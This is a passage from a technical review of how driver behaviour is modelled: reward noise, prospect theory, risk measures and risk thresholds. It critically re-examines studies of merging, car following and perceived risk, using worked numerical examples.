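Even with the scale fixed, β measures everything that the reward fails to explain. Consider again the simple reward for speed, in which the fitted weight is 1 divided by the variance of the observed speeds. Suppose each driver varies around a preferred speed with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. An analyst who knew each driver's preference would find a weight of 1. Now let the preferred speeds differ between drivers with a standard deviation of 2 m/s, let unrecorded motives such as a carsick passenger add another 1 m/s, and let tracking errors add 0.5. If these sources are independent, their variances add up to 1 + 4 + 1 + 0.25 = 6.25, and the weight falls to 0.16. The analyst would rate these drivers as less than a sixth as consistent as they are. (The numbers are invented.)

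Differences between drivers matter in real recordings. Sun and colleagues fitted rewards to 210 trips through roundabouts in the INTERACTION data and predicted another 60. With one reward for everyone, the average error was 9.91 metres. Sorting the trips into three groups with separate rewards cut it to 8.67, and combining the rewards of the 19 most similar trips cut it to 6.46. A model with one reward for everyone can only represent these differences as noise. In simulated data without measurement error, using only the single most similar trip worked best, but in the real data the predictions improved as the researchers combined more trips. Sun and colleagues attribute this to measurement noise and the small number of recordings.

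Holley and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when modelling how drivers respond to merging cars. A single set of weights correctly predicted 65.5% of the held-out drivers who stayed in lane and 80.0% of those who moved over. Using a separate set for each group gave much better predictions, but in real traffic nobody knows in advance which group a driver belongs to. Holley and colleagues suggest that the model lacks some relevant feature or that drivers in similar situations decide differently, and a low β would be consistent with either explanation.

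A missing motive can also do more damage than adding noise. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, the courtesy feature not only improved the predictions for 53 held-out lane changes but also transformed the other weights, which the researchers fitted to 100 lane changes. Scaled so that the weight on reaching the target lane is 1, the weights changed as follows:

| What the driver avoids | Without courtesy | With courtesy |
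|---|---|---|
| Departure from the speed limit | 20,800 | 196 |
| Jerk | 580 | 67,000 |
| Fast steering | 391 | 236 |
| Closeness to other cars | 4.37 | 6.53 |
| Inconvenience to the other driver | not used | 98,900 |

The weight on speed relative to jerk fell by a factor of about 12,000 when courtesy was included. If courtesy had been unrelated to the other features, leaving it out would mainly have lowered β. But considerate lane changes also tend to be smooth, so without a courtesy feature, the weights on the other features had to account for consideration too. Such a large shift also suggests that 100 lane changes are not enough to estimate the weights on speed and jerk precisely. Because all the weights are scaled relative to one of them, they cannot show whether β rose when courtesy was added.

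To separate a driver's real inconsistency from other sources of variation, researchers need to observe the same driver in nearly the same situation several times. The variation between those occasions is an upper limit on the driver's own noise, because it also includes the effects of tracking errors and changes of mood.

### Do errors come independently?

A model with noise on each action usually draws a new error at every step, independent of the last. At ten steps a second, these errors mostly cancel out. If the error in acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², then after ten seconds the error in speed has a standard deviation of only 0.5 m/s. If each error instead lasts a second, the standard deviation is 1.6 m/s, and if one error lasts the whole ten seconds, it is 5 m/s. A driver who misjudges a gap or looks away is likely to make an error that lasts.

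Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models*, used repeated trips by 11 drivers to test two random versions of the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver follows the car ahead. One adds an independent error to the acceleration at each moment, and the other randomly varies the time gap the driver wants to keep. Even with the best of the simulation-based fitting methods, both models predicted too narrow a range of behaviour and missed disturbances that persisted over time. Neither model is Boltzmann-rational, but the first makes the same assumption of independent errors, and its failure counts against that assumption.

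Zhou and colleagues also show that a common way of fitting such models gives the wrong amount of noise. The method simulates many trips, measures each one's squared distance from the real trip and minimises the average. If a driver's speed at some point has a mean of 30 m/s and a standard deviation of 2 m/s, a model with the right mean and a standard deviation of s has an expected squared error of s² + 4, which is smallest when s is zero. The method therefore removes all the model's randomness even though the driver's speed varies, and in a reward model it would push β towards infinity.

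A strictly proper scoring rule avoids this error, because on average only the true distribution gets the best score. The likelihood has this property when the analyst can calculate it exactly. For models that can only be simulated, Zhou and colleagues recommend the energy score, which is the average distance from simulated trips to the real one minus half the average distance between simulated trips. Lower scores are better. In the example, the expected score is 1.60 for s = 0, 1.13 for the correct s = 2, and 1.31 for s = 4. A proper score can only identify the best of the distributions that a model can produce, so a model that assumes independent errors will still lack persistent ones after it is fitted.

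Persistent errors also distort reward weights. If a driver stays slightly above the ideal acceleration for five seconds, a model with independent errors treats this as 50 separate deviations that happen to go in the same direction. A higher weight on speed explains such a run far better than chance does. The analyst will also be too confident in that weight, because the model counts one misjudgement as 50 choices. Applying noise to whole plans makes errors last longer, which may be closer to the truth, but the analyst has to choose how long they last.

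### Improbable crashes and near-identical paths

The softmax rule has two further faults as a description of drivers' errors. The first is that it gives every crash on the list of options some probability, because an exponential is never zero. If the ramp driver has a fourth option, a collision with a reward of −10, its probability at β = 1 is about one in 245,000. If tracking errors or differences between drivers lead the analyst to halve β, the probability rises to about one in 800. Noise unrelated to carelessness can therefore make drivers look about 300 times more likely to crash. The second fault is that the total probability of a crash depends on how many crashes are listed. With 1,000 slightly different collisions at β = 1, it is about one in 250.

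The second fault is that near-identical options count separately, which is why a duplicate way of entering the gap raised the probability of entering at once from 0.67 to 0.80. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, trace the problem to the origin of the rule, which psychologists and economists designed for choices among a few distinct options. Their alternative, called LESS (Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections), divides each exponential by a measure of how crowded that part of the list is:

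P(ξ) ∝ exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ s(ξ, ξ′)

The sum runs over all trajectories ξ′ on the list, including ξ itself. The similarity s is highest when two trajectories have the same features and falls along a bell curve as their features diverge. In the ramp example, each of the two ways of entering has a crowding of about 2, so each counts half, and the probability of entering at once returns to 0.67. Similarly, 1,000 near-identical collisions count as roughly one, though LESS still gives every crash some probability.

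Bobu and colleagues tested the idea by asking people online to choose a path around an obstacle on a grid. With one path on each side, 47.5% chose the left. A separate group saw the same two paths plus two more on the right. The Boltzmann model treats the three right-hand paths as separate options and predicts that 23% of this group would go left, while LESS treats them as one option and predicts 47.5%. The observed share was 41%, which differed from the Boltzmann prediction by a statistically significant amount but not from the LESS prediction. With 37 people in the second group, the extra paths could still have had a moderate effect.

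That experiment did not involve driving, and applying LESS to traffic requires deciding which trajectories count as similar. Bobu and colleagues set the width of the bell curve from the spread of the candidates' features, not from what drivers regard as different. Merging just ahead of a car and merging just behind it can involve similar speeds, accelerations and distances. If the features do not record which car goes first, LESS will treat these opposite decisions as versions of the same one.

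## Do drivers weigh risks as prospect theory says?

Softmax noise makes a driver unpredictable but does not bias the driver towards the wrong option. Cumulative prospect theory (CPT), which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed to explain how people choose between gambles, allows for systematic mistakes. It predicts that people often prefer an option with a lower expected reward, which is the average of its possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. A merge is a gamble because the driver cannot be sure that the car behind will give way.

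### From outcomes to decision weights

Under CPT, a driver judges each outcome x by comparing it with a reference point x₀. The value function is

v(x) = (x − x₀)^α if x is at least x₀

v(x) = −λ(x₀ − x)^α if x is below x₀

An exponent α below 1 means that each additional second saved or lost matters less than the one before. The loss aversion parameter λ sets how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. With λ = 2 and α = 1, a driver dislikes losing three seconds as much as they like saving six. Some versions use a separate exponent for losses.

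CPT also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which come from the function

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

At γ = 1, the weight w(p) equals the probability p. At γ = 0.674, the value one study of drivers found, a 5% chance gets a weight of about 11.5% and a 90% chance gets about 76%. With this γ, the function overweights probabilities below about 37% and underweights those above.

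When an option has several possible outcomes, the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. Suppose entering a gap saves six seconds with a probability of 5%, four seconds with 85% and one second with 10%. (The numbers in this example and the next are invented.) The best outcome gets a weight of w(0.05), or 11.5%. The middle one gets w(0.90) − w(0.05), or 65%, and the worst gets the remaining 24%. The best and worst outcomes therefore get more weight than their probabilities, and the middle one gets less. For losses, the calculation starts from the worst loss, often with a separate γ.

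Suppose entering saves four seconds 19 times in 20, and otherwise forces an emergency stop that is as bad as losing 40 seconds. Waiting scores zero. Entering is better on expected reward, which is 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 40 = 1.8. With λ = 2, α = 1 and γ = 0.674, its prospect-theory value is 0.84 × 4 − 2 × 0.115 × 40 = −5.9, so the driver waits. Either distortion alone would reverse the choice, since the value is −1.3 with only the decision weights and −0.2 with only loss aversion. An analyst who assumed that the driver maximises expected reward would have to attribute the wait to a stronger dislike of emergency stops, and would therefore overestimate the safety weight.

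We cannot tell from the wait alone which distortion caused it, because the loss-aversion coefficient λ, the decision weight and the penalty for an emergency stop affect the choice only through their product. Observing the driver face the same stop at several probabilities would help to estimate γ, which controls how the decision weight varies with probability. But λ and the penalty still can't be separated unless the same feature sometimes counts as a gain and sometimes as a loss.

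To allow for noise, researchers usually replace each option's reward in the softmax rule with its CPT value. When α, λ and γ all equal 1, this model reduces to the Boltzmann-rational driver, so that driver is the natural baseline for testing CPT.

### Do drivers overweight rare events?

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied CPT to drivers joining a roundabout, using 67 encounters from the INTERACTION data. The joining driver either passes ahead of a car already on the roundabout or yields to it. Yielding has a certain outcome. Passing gives a clear run if the other driver gives way, and otherwise the joining driver has to brake. The researchers set the probability that the other driver gives way with a formula:

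p = 1 / (1 + exp(t_own − t_other))

Here t_own and t_other are the times in seconds the two cars would take to reach the point where their paths cross. If the joining car would arrive two seconds earlier, p is 88%.

The researchers first used maximum-entropy IRL to learn weights for speed, acceleration, jerk and safety from trajectories that involved no decision to pass or yield. They then fixed those weights and fitted α and γ to the drivers' decisions. They found α = 0.98, which makes the value function almost linear, and γ = 0.67, which distorts the probabilities in the direction CPT predicts.

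The model correctly predicted 95.5% of decisions. A time-to-collision rule, under which the car with the shorter time to the crossing point goes first, correctly predicted 81.8%. These percentages match 21 and 18 correct predictions out of 22, so the model's advantage may come from only three encounters, although sample sizes that are larger multiples of 22 would also fit.

A neural network scored 97% when the researchers cut the encounters into 2,680 one-second frames and shuffled them, which put frames from the same encounter in both the training and the test data. When they kept all frames from an encounter in the same set, the score fell to 65%.

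The result does not show that drivers distort probabilities. The time-to-collision rule lacks both CPT and the learned reward weights, so either difference could explain its lower score. Sun and colleagues did not fit the expected-utility version of their model (α = γ = 1) for comparison. Because their α is close to 1, that comparison would mainly have shown how much γ contributes. They also fit the model in two stages, so any error in the reward weights, including their overall size, can distort α and γ.

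A γ below 1 could even correct an error in the probability formula. Suppose the joining car would arrive two seconds earlier, and its driver knows from experience that drivers in the other car's position give way 74% of the time. The formula gives 88%, which a γ of 0.674 turns into 74%. The joining driver would then appear to have the bias that CPT predicts, despite judging the odds correctly.

The printed equations also conflict. If p is the probability that the other driver gives way, CPT should value passing at

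w(p) · v(other gives way) + [1 − w(p)] · v(other does not)

Equation 11 of the study pairs p with the outcome in which the other driver gives way, but equation 13 swaps the two decision weights. At p = 0.9, that outcome would get a weight of 24% instead of 76%, and passing would look worse as the other driver became more likely to give way. This is probably a misprint, because the model scored well and a model with this error should predict badly. If the software used the equation as printed, the fitted γ has no clear meaning.

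Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) compared cumulative prospect theory (CPT) with a Boltzmann-rational model based on expected reward in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, but they asked people what they would do instead of watching them drive. Thirty people recruited online imagined approaching a yellow light while returning a rental car. Running a red light would cost them $500, while stopping would make them late and bring a separate fine. The chance of the light turning red was either 5%, which made accelerating the better choice, or 95%, which made stopping better.

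Most participants chose to stop in both cases. They did so with or without an eight-second time limit, and whether they read the probability as a number or learned how often the light had turned red for earlier cars. Probability weighting alone can explain why most stopped when the probability was 5%. If the late fee were $40, accelerating would cost less than the fee on average, at $25, but with γ = 0.674 and α = 1 the risk of the ticket would feel like $58.

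The researchers measured how far each model's predicted shares were from the observed ones with the logarithm of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, where lower is better. CPT scored −5.7 and the Boltzmann-rational model −3.3. CPT did better only in the 5% case, where most people chose the option with the lower expected reward. The Boltzmann-rational model cannot reproduce such a majority at any β, so a model that included any additional reason to stop could have beaten it. Participants might have disliked breaking the law or feared a collision, and the story assigned no value to either.

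The CPT model also had five more parameters, and the researchers scored both models on the same answers they had used for fitting. In simulated data, CPT fit better even when drivers made the opposite mistake and ran a light that turned red 95% of the time. Because CPT can fit both mistakes after the fact, it needs to be tested on new choices. The reported significance levels are no substitute for that test. They appear to be based on the number of draws from the fitting algorithm instead of the number of people, since a related test with 50 participants has 29 degrees of freedom, which matches the 30 draws.

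Kwon and colleagues ran a better test with 17 people playing two maze games, fitting the models to each player's choices in one maze and scoring them on the other. CPT predicted choices in the second maze significantly better. In that maze, 12 players preferred a 5% chance of 25 points to a certain 2 points. In another choice, 15 preferred a safe 0.9 points, with a 5% chance of 0.1 more, to 1.6 points with a 5% chance of losing 10. Both majorities gave up expected points, the first by gambling and the second by avoiding a gamble. A general dislike of risk explains only the second choice, whereas overweighting the 5% chance explains both. But the players knew the probabilities from the rules, while drivers have to learn from traffic how often others give way, and people may weigh risks learned from experience differently.

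### Losses of speed

Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber (2015), in *From Behavioral Psychology to Acceleration Modeling*, studied loss aversion in car following. In their model, speeding up is a gain and slowing down is a loss. The driver values an acceleration a, in m/s², at

V(a) = a · [λ + ½(1 − λ)(1 + tanh a)] · (1 + a²)^((α − 1)/2)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. For large accelerations V is close to a^α, and for hard braking it is close to −λ|a|^α, as in CPT. With λ = 4 and α = 0.3, V is 1.35 for speeding up at 3 m/s² and −5.35 for slowing down at the same rate. At 1 m/s² the asymmetry is smaller, with values of 1.07 and −2.86, because the formula smooths the value function's kink at zero.

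A driver who cared only about V would always accelerate. The full utility therefore subtracts the risk of hitting the car ahead:

U(a) = V(a) − C · p_crash(a)

C is the crash weight. To estimate the probability of a crash, the driver imagines holding the chosen acceleration for the next five seconds while the car ahead keeps its speed. The driver's estimate of that speed has a standard error of 8%.

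Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 30 metres, and the minimum gap in the model is three metres. If the driver holds the same speed, a crash happens only if the car ahead covers at least 27 metres less than expected in five seconds, which has a probability of about 0.04%. Accelerating at 1 m/s² reduces the margin to 14.5 metres and raises the probability to 3.5%. With a crash weight of 100,000, the expected crash penalty rises from about 37 to 3,500, far more than the 1.07 gained by accelerating.

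The model does not distort the crash probability, so it uses cumulative prospect theory's value function but not its decision weights. The driver then chooses an acceleration at random, with a probability density proportional to exp(βU(a)). Errors last for about 20 seconds, so they cancel out more slowly than independent errors would. A separate limit based on the driver's desired speed restricts acceleration on an open road.

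Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber calibrated the model on two 15-minute NGSIM recordings of the I-80 motorway, which contain 2,052 and 1,836 vehicles. They simulated each driver behind the recorded path of the car ahead and looked for the parameters that best reproduced the driver's speed. For this they used a genetic algorithm, which starts with ten sets of parameters, combines and randomly alters them, and keeps the ten best sets in each round. The average fitted values were close to the starting values:

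| Parameter | Starting value | First recording | Second recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion λ | 4 | 3.97 | 3.85 |
| Exponent α | 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Crash weight C | 100,000 | 97,077 | 97,556 |
| Time over which the driver foresees a crash | 5 s | 5.09 s | 5.04 s |
| Error in judging the other car's speed | 8% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Inverse temperature β | 5 | 5.33 | 5.37 |

These results suggest that drivers mind losing speed about four times as much as they like gaining it, but that figure may reflect where the algorithm started. The algorithm began near a λ of 4 and stopped when the error reached 15% or no longer improved. The individual estimates of λ range from 0.2 to about 9.9. Drivers may really differ this much, or the recordings may contain too little information to estimate λ reliably.

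The model's formula for steady following supports the second explanation. At 20 m/s, the starting values give a gap of 39.0 metres. Removing loss aversion by setting λ to 1 lengthens the gap to only 40.6 metres, and multiplying the crash weight by ten lengthens it to only 42.9 metres. Long stretches of steady following therefore contain little information about either parameter. Loss aversion makes the modelled driver follow slightly more closely because the driver wants to avoid losing speed.

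Speeding up and braking are more informative, but they may not separate loss aversion from comfort. With α = 1 and no smoothing, the loss-averse value of an acceleration is exactly

½(1 + λ)a − ½(λ − 1)|a|

At λ = 4 this equals 2.5a − 1.5|a|, a reward for gaining speed minus an ordinary comfort penalty for pressing either pedal hard. The model has no separate comfort feature, so any discomfort the drivers felt could appear as loss aversion.

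To validate the model, the researchers used the most common parameter values from each recording to predict every driver in the other. The average relative error in speed was 0.33 for the first recording and 0.31 for the second, about twice the 0.15 they had aimed for when fitting. They attribute roughly three quarters of the squared error to differences between drivers. They did not fit another model to the same vehicles, so these errors do not show whether prospect theory improved the predictions.

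*A behavioral microeconomic foundation for car-following models* (Hamdar, Dixit and colleagues, 2020) later came closer to an expected-utility baseline. Using 1,000 trajectories, it compared the prospect-theory value function with constant relative risk aversion, a utility curve that economists usually use without a reference point, and with an exponential variant of that curve. It reports acceptable errors for all three, with prospect theory fitting best and the exponential variant second. However, the three curves differ in more than their treatment of losses, so the ranking does not isolate the effect of loss aversion. Refitting the prospect-theory curve with λ = 1 would isolate that effect.

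### Losses of safety

Loss aversion might matter more for safety than for speed. *Risk appetite-enhanced game-theoretic approach for modelling mandatory lane-changing behaviour* (Wang, Wang and He, 2026) models a merge as a game in which time saved is a gain and danger is a loss. The driver on the ramp merges or waits, and the driver behind the gap accelerates, holds speed or brakes. The model predicts a Nash equilibrium, a pair of actions in which neither driver could do better by changing only their own action. Other researchers have instead combined cumulative prospect theory with level-k reasoning.

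On held-out NGSIM encounters, the model correctly predicted 91.5% of decisions at the US-101 site and 92.0% at the I-80 site. Three older game-theoretic models scored between 77% and 85%. *A Repeated Game Freeway Lane Changing Model* (Kang and Rakha, 2020) had already reported about 86% on NGSIM merges for a model in which earlier decisions affect later ones, but it used a different selection of encounters.

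The older models also measure payoffs differently from the new one. The new model has 27 payoff coefficients for each site, with a separate set for every combination of actions, and this flexibility may account for much of its accuracy. Wang and colleagues also split the data randomly by encounter, so the same vehicle could appear in both the training and test data.

They tried values of λ from 1.25 to 2 but not the loss-neutral value of 1. According to the printed formulas, that comparison would have made no difference. Apart from a common scale factor, the payoff is

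[η/(1 + η)] · G^α − [1/(1 + η)] · λS^α, where η = λφ^α

G is the benefit from saving time, S is the danger, and φ is the true weight of time relative to safety. Substituting for η gives

[λ/(1 + η)] · [(φG)^α − S^α]

If φ is the same for every action, λ only multiplies all the payoffs by the same positive number. It cannot change which action is best or where the equilibrium lies, because the weighting function exactly offsets the loss aversion. The model's accuracy varied somewhat with λ in the tests, but under these formulas that variation must come from something else, such as the random starting points of the fitting. So the model's high score is not evidence that drivers are averse to losses of safety.

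### What a driver counts as a loss

These models set the reference point differently. Hamdar, Mahmassani and Treiber use the driver's current speed. Sun and colleagues use zero on the reward scale and treat every outcome as a gain, which removes λ from the model. Wang and colleagues assign time to gains and danger to losses in advance. Rahmani and colleagues' survey describes prospect-balancing theory, in which drivers choose a speed by weighing an earlier arrival against a better chance of not crashing. Avoiding a collision is a gain for a driver who expects danger, but it only prevents a loss for one who takes safety for granted.

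The choice of reference point can reverse a prediction. Suppose a driver wants to travel at 30 m/s but is behind a truck going 25 m/s. Moving out gives an even chance of reaching 28 m/s or getting stuck at 22 m/s. Assume that λ is 2, α is 0.88 and the probabilities are undistorted. (These numbers are also invented.) Measured from the current speed of 25 m/s, moving out gives an even chance of gaining or losing 3 m/s. Its value is −1.3, compared with zero for staying, so the driver stays. Measured from the desired speed of 30 m/s, staying is a certain loss of 5 m/s, with a value of −8.2. Moving out means a loss of either 2 or 8 m/s, with a value of −8.1, so the driver moves out.

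If the reference point is 30 m/s, all these outcomes are losses. λ then multiplies every value by the same factor, which has the same effect on the choice as raising β. The yellow-light experiment has the same limitation if participants think of both fines as losses. The analyst can separate λ from β only with a choice that involves both gains and losses, and needs to know the reference point to recognise one.

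A reference point set at the current speed also moves whenever the driver speeds up or slows down. With α = 1 and λ = 4, slowing from 30 to 20 m/s counts as a loss of 40 and returning to 30 m/s as a gain of 10, so the driver ends at the original speed with a net loss of 30. If the reference stays at 30 m/s, returning to that speed only removes a loss, and the total loss depends on how long the driver spends below it.

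Other possible reference points are the speed limit, the speed of surrounding traffic and the driver's expected arrival time. An analyst can compare a driver's speed with the first two using overhead video, but the video does not show when the driver expects to arrive. A simulator experiment could test arrival time by giving people different deadlines in the same traffic. If arriving on time is the reference point, the risk people accept to save another second should change sharply around the deadline, and that change should move with the deadline.

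## Do other accounts of risk fit drivers better?

Cumulative prospect theory (CPT) needs a reference point, which researchers can rarely observe. Two other accounts of risk don't need one. Drivers may still weigh risk against time but focus on the worst outcomes, or they may drive as they like until the danger reaches a personal limit.

### Averaging over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst share q of cases, where cost is reward with its sign reversed. For a continuous cost Z,

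CVaR_q(Z) = E[Z | Z ≥ z_q]

where z_q is the cost that Z exceeds with probability q. At q = 1 this is the ordinary average, and the driver is risk-neutral. As q approaches zero, only the worst outcome counts.

In the earlier example, a gap usually saves four seconds, but one time in 20 it forces an emergency stop as bad as losing 40 seconds. A risk-neutral driver enters. At q = 0.2, the worst fifth of cases contains all the emergency stops (5%) and some of the successful merges (15%). CVaR is then a loss of (0.05 × 40 − 0.15 × 4)/0.2 = 7, and waiting loses nothing, so the driver waits. Above q = 0.55, the driver enters. But a risk-neutral driver would also wait if the stop were as bad as losing more than 76 seconds, so q and the safety weight cannot be estimated separately from a single decision.

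CVaR is one of the coherent risk measures, which satisfy four conditions:

- A plan that costs no more than another in every case is no riskier.
- Adding a fixed cost to every outcome adds the same amount to the risk.
- Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
- The risk of two costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

The second condition rules out a reference point, because an extra minute's delay on every option cannot change the driver's choice.

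Any coherent risk measure on a finite set of outcomes can be written as the worst average cost over a set of probability distributions, called the risk envelope:

ρ(Z) = max Σ p′ᵢZᵢ, over all p′ in the envelope

For CVaR at q = 0.2, the envelope allows the probability of an emergency stop to be as high as 0.05/0.2 = 25%. At 25%, the average cost is 0.25 × 40 − 0.75 × 4, which is 7 again. A wide envelope can mean that the driver dislikes risk or is unsure of the probabilities, and the formula is the same in both cases.

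### Following an erratic driver

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, inferred risk envelopes for ten people in a driving simulator. Participants had to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds, the leading car randomly carried on as before, accelerated or braked (30% probability each), or changed lane (10%). Participants knew about these four manoeuvres but not their probabilities. After a minute of practice, each person drove for one minute for training data and another for test data.

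In the model, the driver plans two manoeuvres ahead, each lasting 1.5 seconds. The driver has 15 possible sequences of steering and acceleration for the first manoeuvre and five for the second. Singh and colleagues obtained these sequences by clustering each participant's own training data. The model calculates the risk of each plan from the weighted features and the envelope, and the driver chooses a plan by the softmax rule. Singh and colleagues used maximum likelihood to fit the feature weights and the upper and lower bounds on the probability of each manoeuvre, which define the envelope. Their risk-neutral model had the same features and planning horizon but used the true probabilities.

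On the test data, the risk-sensitive model predicted the distance between the cars with less error than the risk-neutral model for all ten participants. The reduction ranged from 2.6% to 22.0% and averaged about 11%. It was largest for participant 2, who stayed about six car lengths behind. Risk sensitivity mattered most when the cars came within four car lengths of each other. At one such moment, the risk-sensitive model gave a probability of about 89% to the braking that followed, while the risk-neutral model gave higher probabilities to paths that closed the gap further. When the cars were five or six lengths apart, the risk-sensitive model sometimes did worse because it predicted braking too early. The two models did about equally well for participant 4, who followed at about three car lengths.

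The extra flexibility also changed the recovered weights. These are the weights for participants 2 and 5, on a scale where all six feature weights add up to 1:

| What the driver avoids | Participant 2, risk-neutral | Participant 2, risk-sensitive | Participant 5, risk-neutral | Participant 5, risk-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coming closer than 2.5 metres | 0.047 | 0.092 | 0.188 | 0.075 |
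| Falling further behind | 0.559 | 0.517 | 0.231 | 0.635 |
| Difference in speed | 0.105 | 0.099 | 0.317 | 0.186 |
| Jerk | 0.233 | 0.235 | 0.062 | 0.056 |

At 2.5 metres the cars are about to collide. Singh and colleagues call participant 2's two sets of weights extremely similar, but the weight on coming too close doubled relative to the weight on falling behind. For participant 5, that relative weight fell by a factor of seven.

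These results do not show that the participants were averse to risk, because some may have misjudged what the leader would do. In Participant 2's envelope, the probability that the leader brakes ranges from about 50% to 85%, but the true probability was 30%. In Participant 5's envelope, braking is very unlikely, which is a strange belief for someone afraid of a crash. Both envelopes exclude the true probabilities. The risk-neutral model could not represent such mistakes. A fairer comparison would let it fit one set of probabilities for each participant and still take the ordinary average.

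The sideways errors also fell by about 11% on average, although most of the danger came from the leader speeding up and braking. Singh and colleagues consider the two models comparable on this measure because the errors were below half a metre. But a similar percentage gain where there was less danger suggests that some of the improvement came from flexibility alone.

### Driving up to a limit

CVaR still treats risk as something to trade against time. Several older theories of driving instead give the driver a target or a limit. In psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, drivers aim for a certain level of risk, so they speed up on a safer road until the risk returns to that level. Ray Fuller's task-difficulty homeostasis replaces risk with the demands of driving relative to the driver's ability, so drivers slow down when they answer the phone and speed up when they find the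 road too easy.

Risto Näätänen and Heikki Summala proposed a risk threshold instead of a target. Drivers correct their course or speed only when the risk they perceive exceeds the threshold. This is a form of satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on a solution that is good enough. *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions* points out that a threshold also saves mental effort, because drivers need to rethink a plan only when it stops being safe enough.

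The mathematical difference is small. A driver who trades off risk maximises R(ξ) − w · risk(ξ), where R now covers only comfort and progress. A driver with a limit C maximises R(ξ) among the trajectories whose risk is at most C. A model can also mix the two, as Calvert, Happee and Wang do in *A risk-based driver behaviour model*, which includes personal thresholds for headway and for the time until the car crosses a lane line in a model that optimises several criteria.

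Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned the threshold theory into a working model. It gives each object on or beside the road a cost according to how dangerous it would be to hit. It multiplies this cost by a risk field, which represents the driver's belief about where the car might end up, and adds up the products over the whole scene. The field has the form

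F = h(s − vT)² · exp(−d²/2σ²)

Here, s is the distance ahead along the predicted path, d is the sideways distance from that path, v is the speed, T is how many seconds the driver looks ahead, and h is a constant. The field ends at s = vT. Its width σ grows with s and with the steering angle. If T is three seconds, the field at an object 20 metres ahead on the path is 16 times as high at 20 m/s as at 10 m/s. In the model, the driver aims for a desired speed and slows or steers only when the total risk exceeds their threshold.

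Kolekar and colleagues set the parameters using one 25-year-old volunteer, who drove a simulated track ten times normally and another ten times at a higher speed. They then compared the model with published studies of seven situations, including curves, narrow lanes, parked cars and car following. The model reproduced many of the trends, such as slowing down in tight curves and keeping a nearly constant time headway at different speeds. However, it did not return properly to its own lane after overtaking, because an empty oncoming lane posed no risk above the threshold. The researchers compared only trends, not trajectories, and did not test a model with the same risk field and a continuous penalty. Such a model would also slow down in tight curves, so the trends support the risk field more than the threshold.

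Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2024), in *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior*, found more specific signs of a threshold. Nine pairs of people took part in 990 simulated merges, controlling only their acceleration. They tended to hold one acceleration for a while and then switch to another, rather than adjust it continuously. The model reproduces this pattern by changing its plan when the perceived risk of collision rises above an upper threshold, or stays below a lower one for long enough. But the researchers fitted the thresholds to the same experiment, and they had told participants to keep their initial speed and avoid a collision, which is close to an instruction to satisfice. Drivers with no threshold, who traded off risk against other goals but reconsidered only occasionally, would produce similar steps.

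### A limit on task difficulty

Kashifi (2025), in *Modelling Intra-driver Behavioral Adaptation through Risk Sensitivity and Regime Transitions*, built Fuller's theory into IDM+, a version of the Intelligent Driver Model. IDM+ calculates one acceleration for reaching the desired speed and another for keeping a safe gap, and uses the lower of the two. Kashifi adds a third candidate:

a[1 − (vτ/s)ⁿ/(1 − κ)]

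In this formula, a is the maximum acceleration, s is the gap to the car ahead, τ is the desired time headway and vτ/s measures task difficulty. The new parameters are κ, the driver's sensitivity to risk, and n, which sets how sharply the driver responds.

Kashifi fitted both models to 32 simulator drivers, with and without a handheld phone conversation, and to 396 pairs of cars on the I-80 motorway in NGSIM. On the validation data, the average error in the gap fell in all three cases:

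| Data | IDM+ | With task difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, no phone | 3.63 m | 2.63 m |
| Simulator, phone conversation | 3.21 m | 2.32 m |
| NGSIM | 5.32 m | 4.81 m |

The better fit does not show that drivers adapt only when they are overloaded. The average NGSIM values are κ = 0.6, τ = 1.65 seconds and a minimum gap of 2.26 metres, and the most common n is 3. With these values, the third formula controls steady following whenever the gap exceeds about nine metres and the car is below its desired speed. It then produces a constant headway of 2.2 seconds, so what Kashifi calls behavioural adaptation is, for these values, ordinary following at a longer headway than τ. The average τ also fell from 2.06 seconds in IDM+ to 1.65, so the new formula changed what the desired headway means.

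The model also does not predict the effect of a phone call, because its measure of task difficulty leaves out the conversation and Kashifi fitted the two simulator conditions separately. The average κ was almost the same in both, at 0.59 without the phone and 0.60 with it, while τ rose from 1.29 to 1.55 seconds. To test Fuller's theory, one could fit the model to normal driving, add an independent measure of the mental demands of the call, and predict each driver's gap during the call.

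### Does felt risk match computed risk?

Any model that limits felt risk needs a way to calculate it from the scene. *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people who watched videos of an automated car on a motorway. Viewers rated the most dangerous moment in each short clip. The researchers used these ratings to estimate, on a scale from 0 to 10, how perceived risk changed throughout 105 scripted events. They then tried to predict these risk curves from the cars' movements.

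In events left out of the training data, a neural network predicted perceived risk with an average error of 0.51 points. The error was 2.12 for Kolekar and colleagues' risk field and 1.62 for a formula based on how hard a collision would be to avoid, although He and colleagues had refitted both to the same training events. Perceived risk therefore depends closely on speeds and distances, but neither formula captures the relationship well. The network also relied more on signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the braking needed to avoid a crash, when perceived risk was rising than when it was stable.

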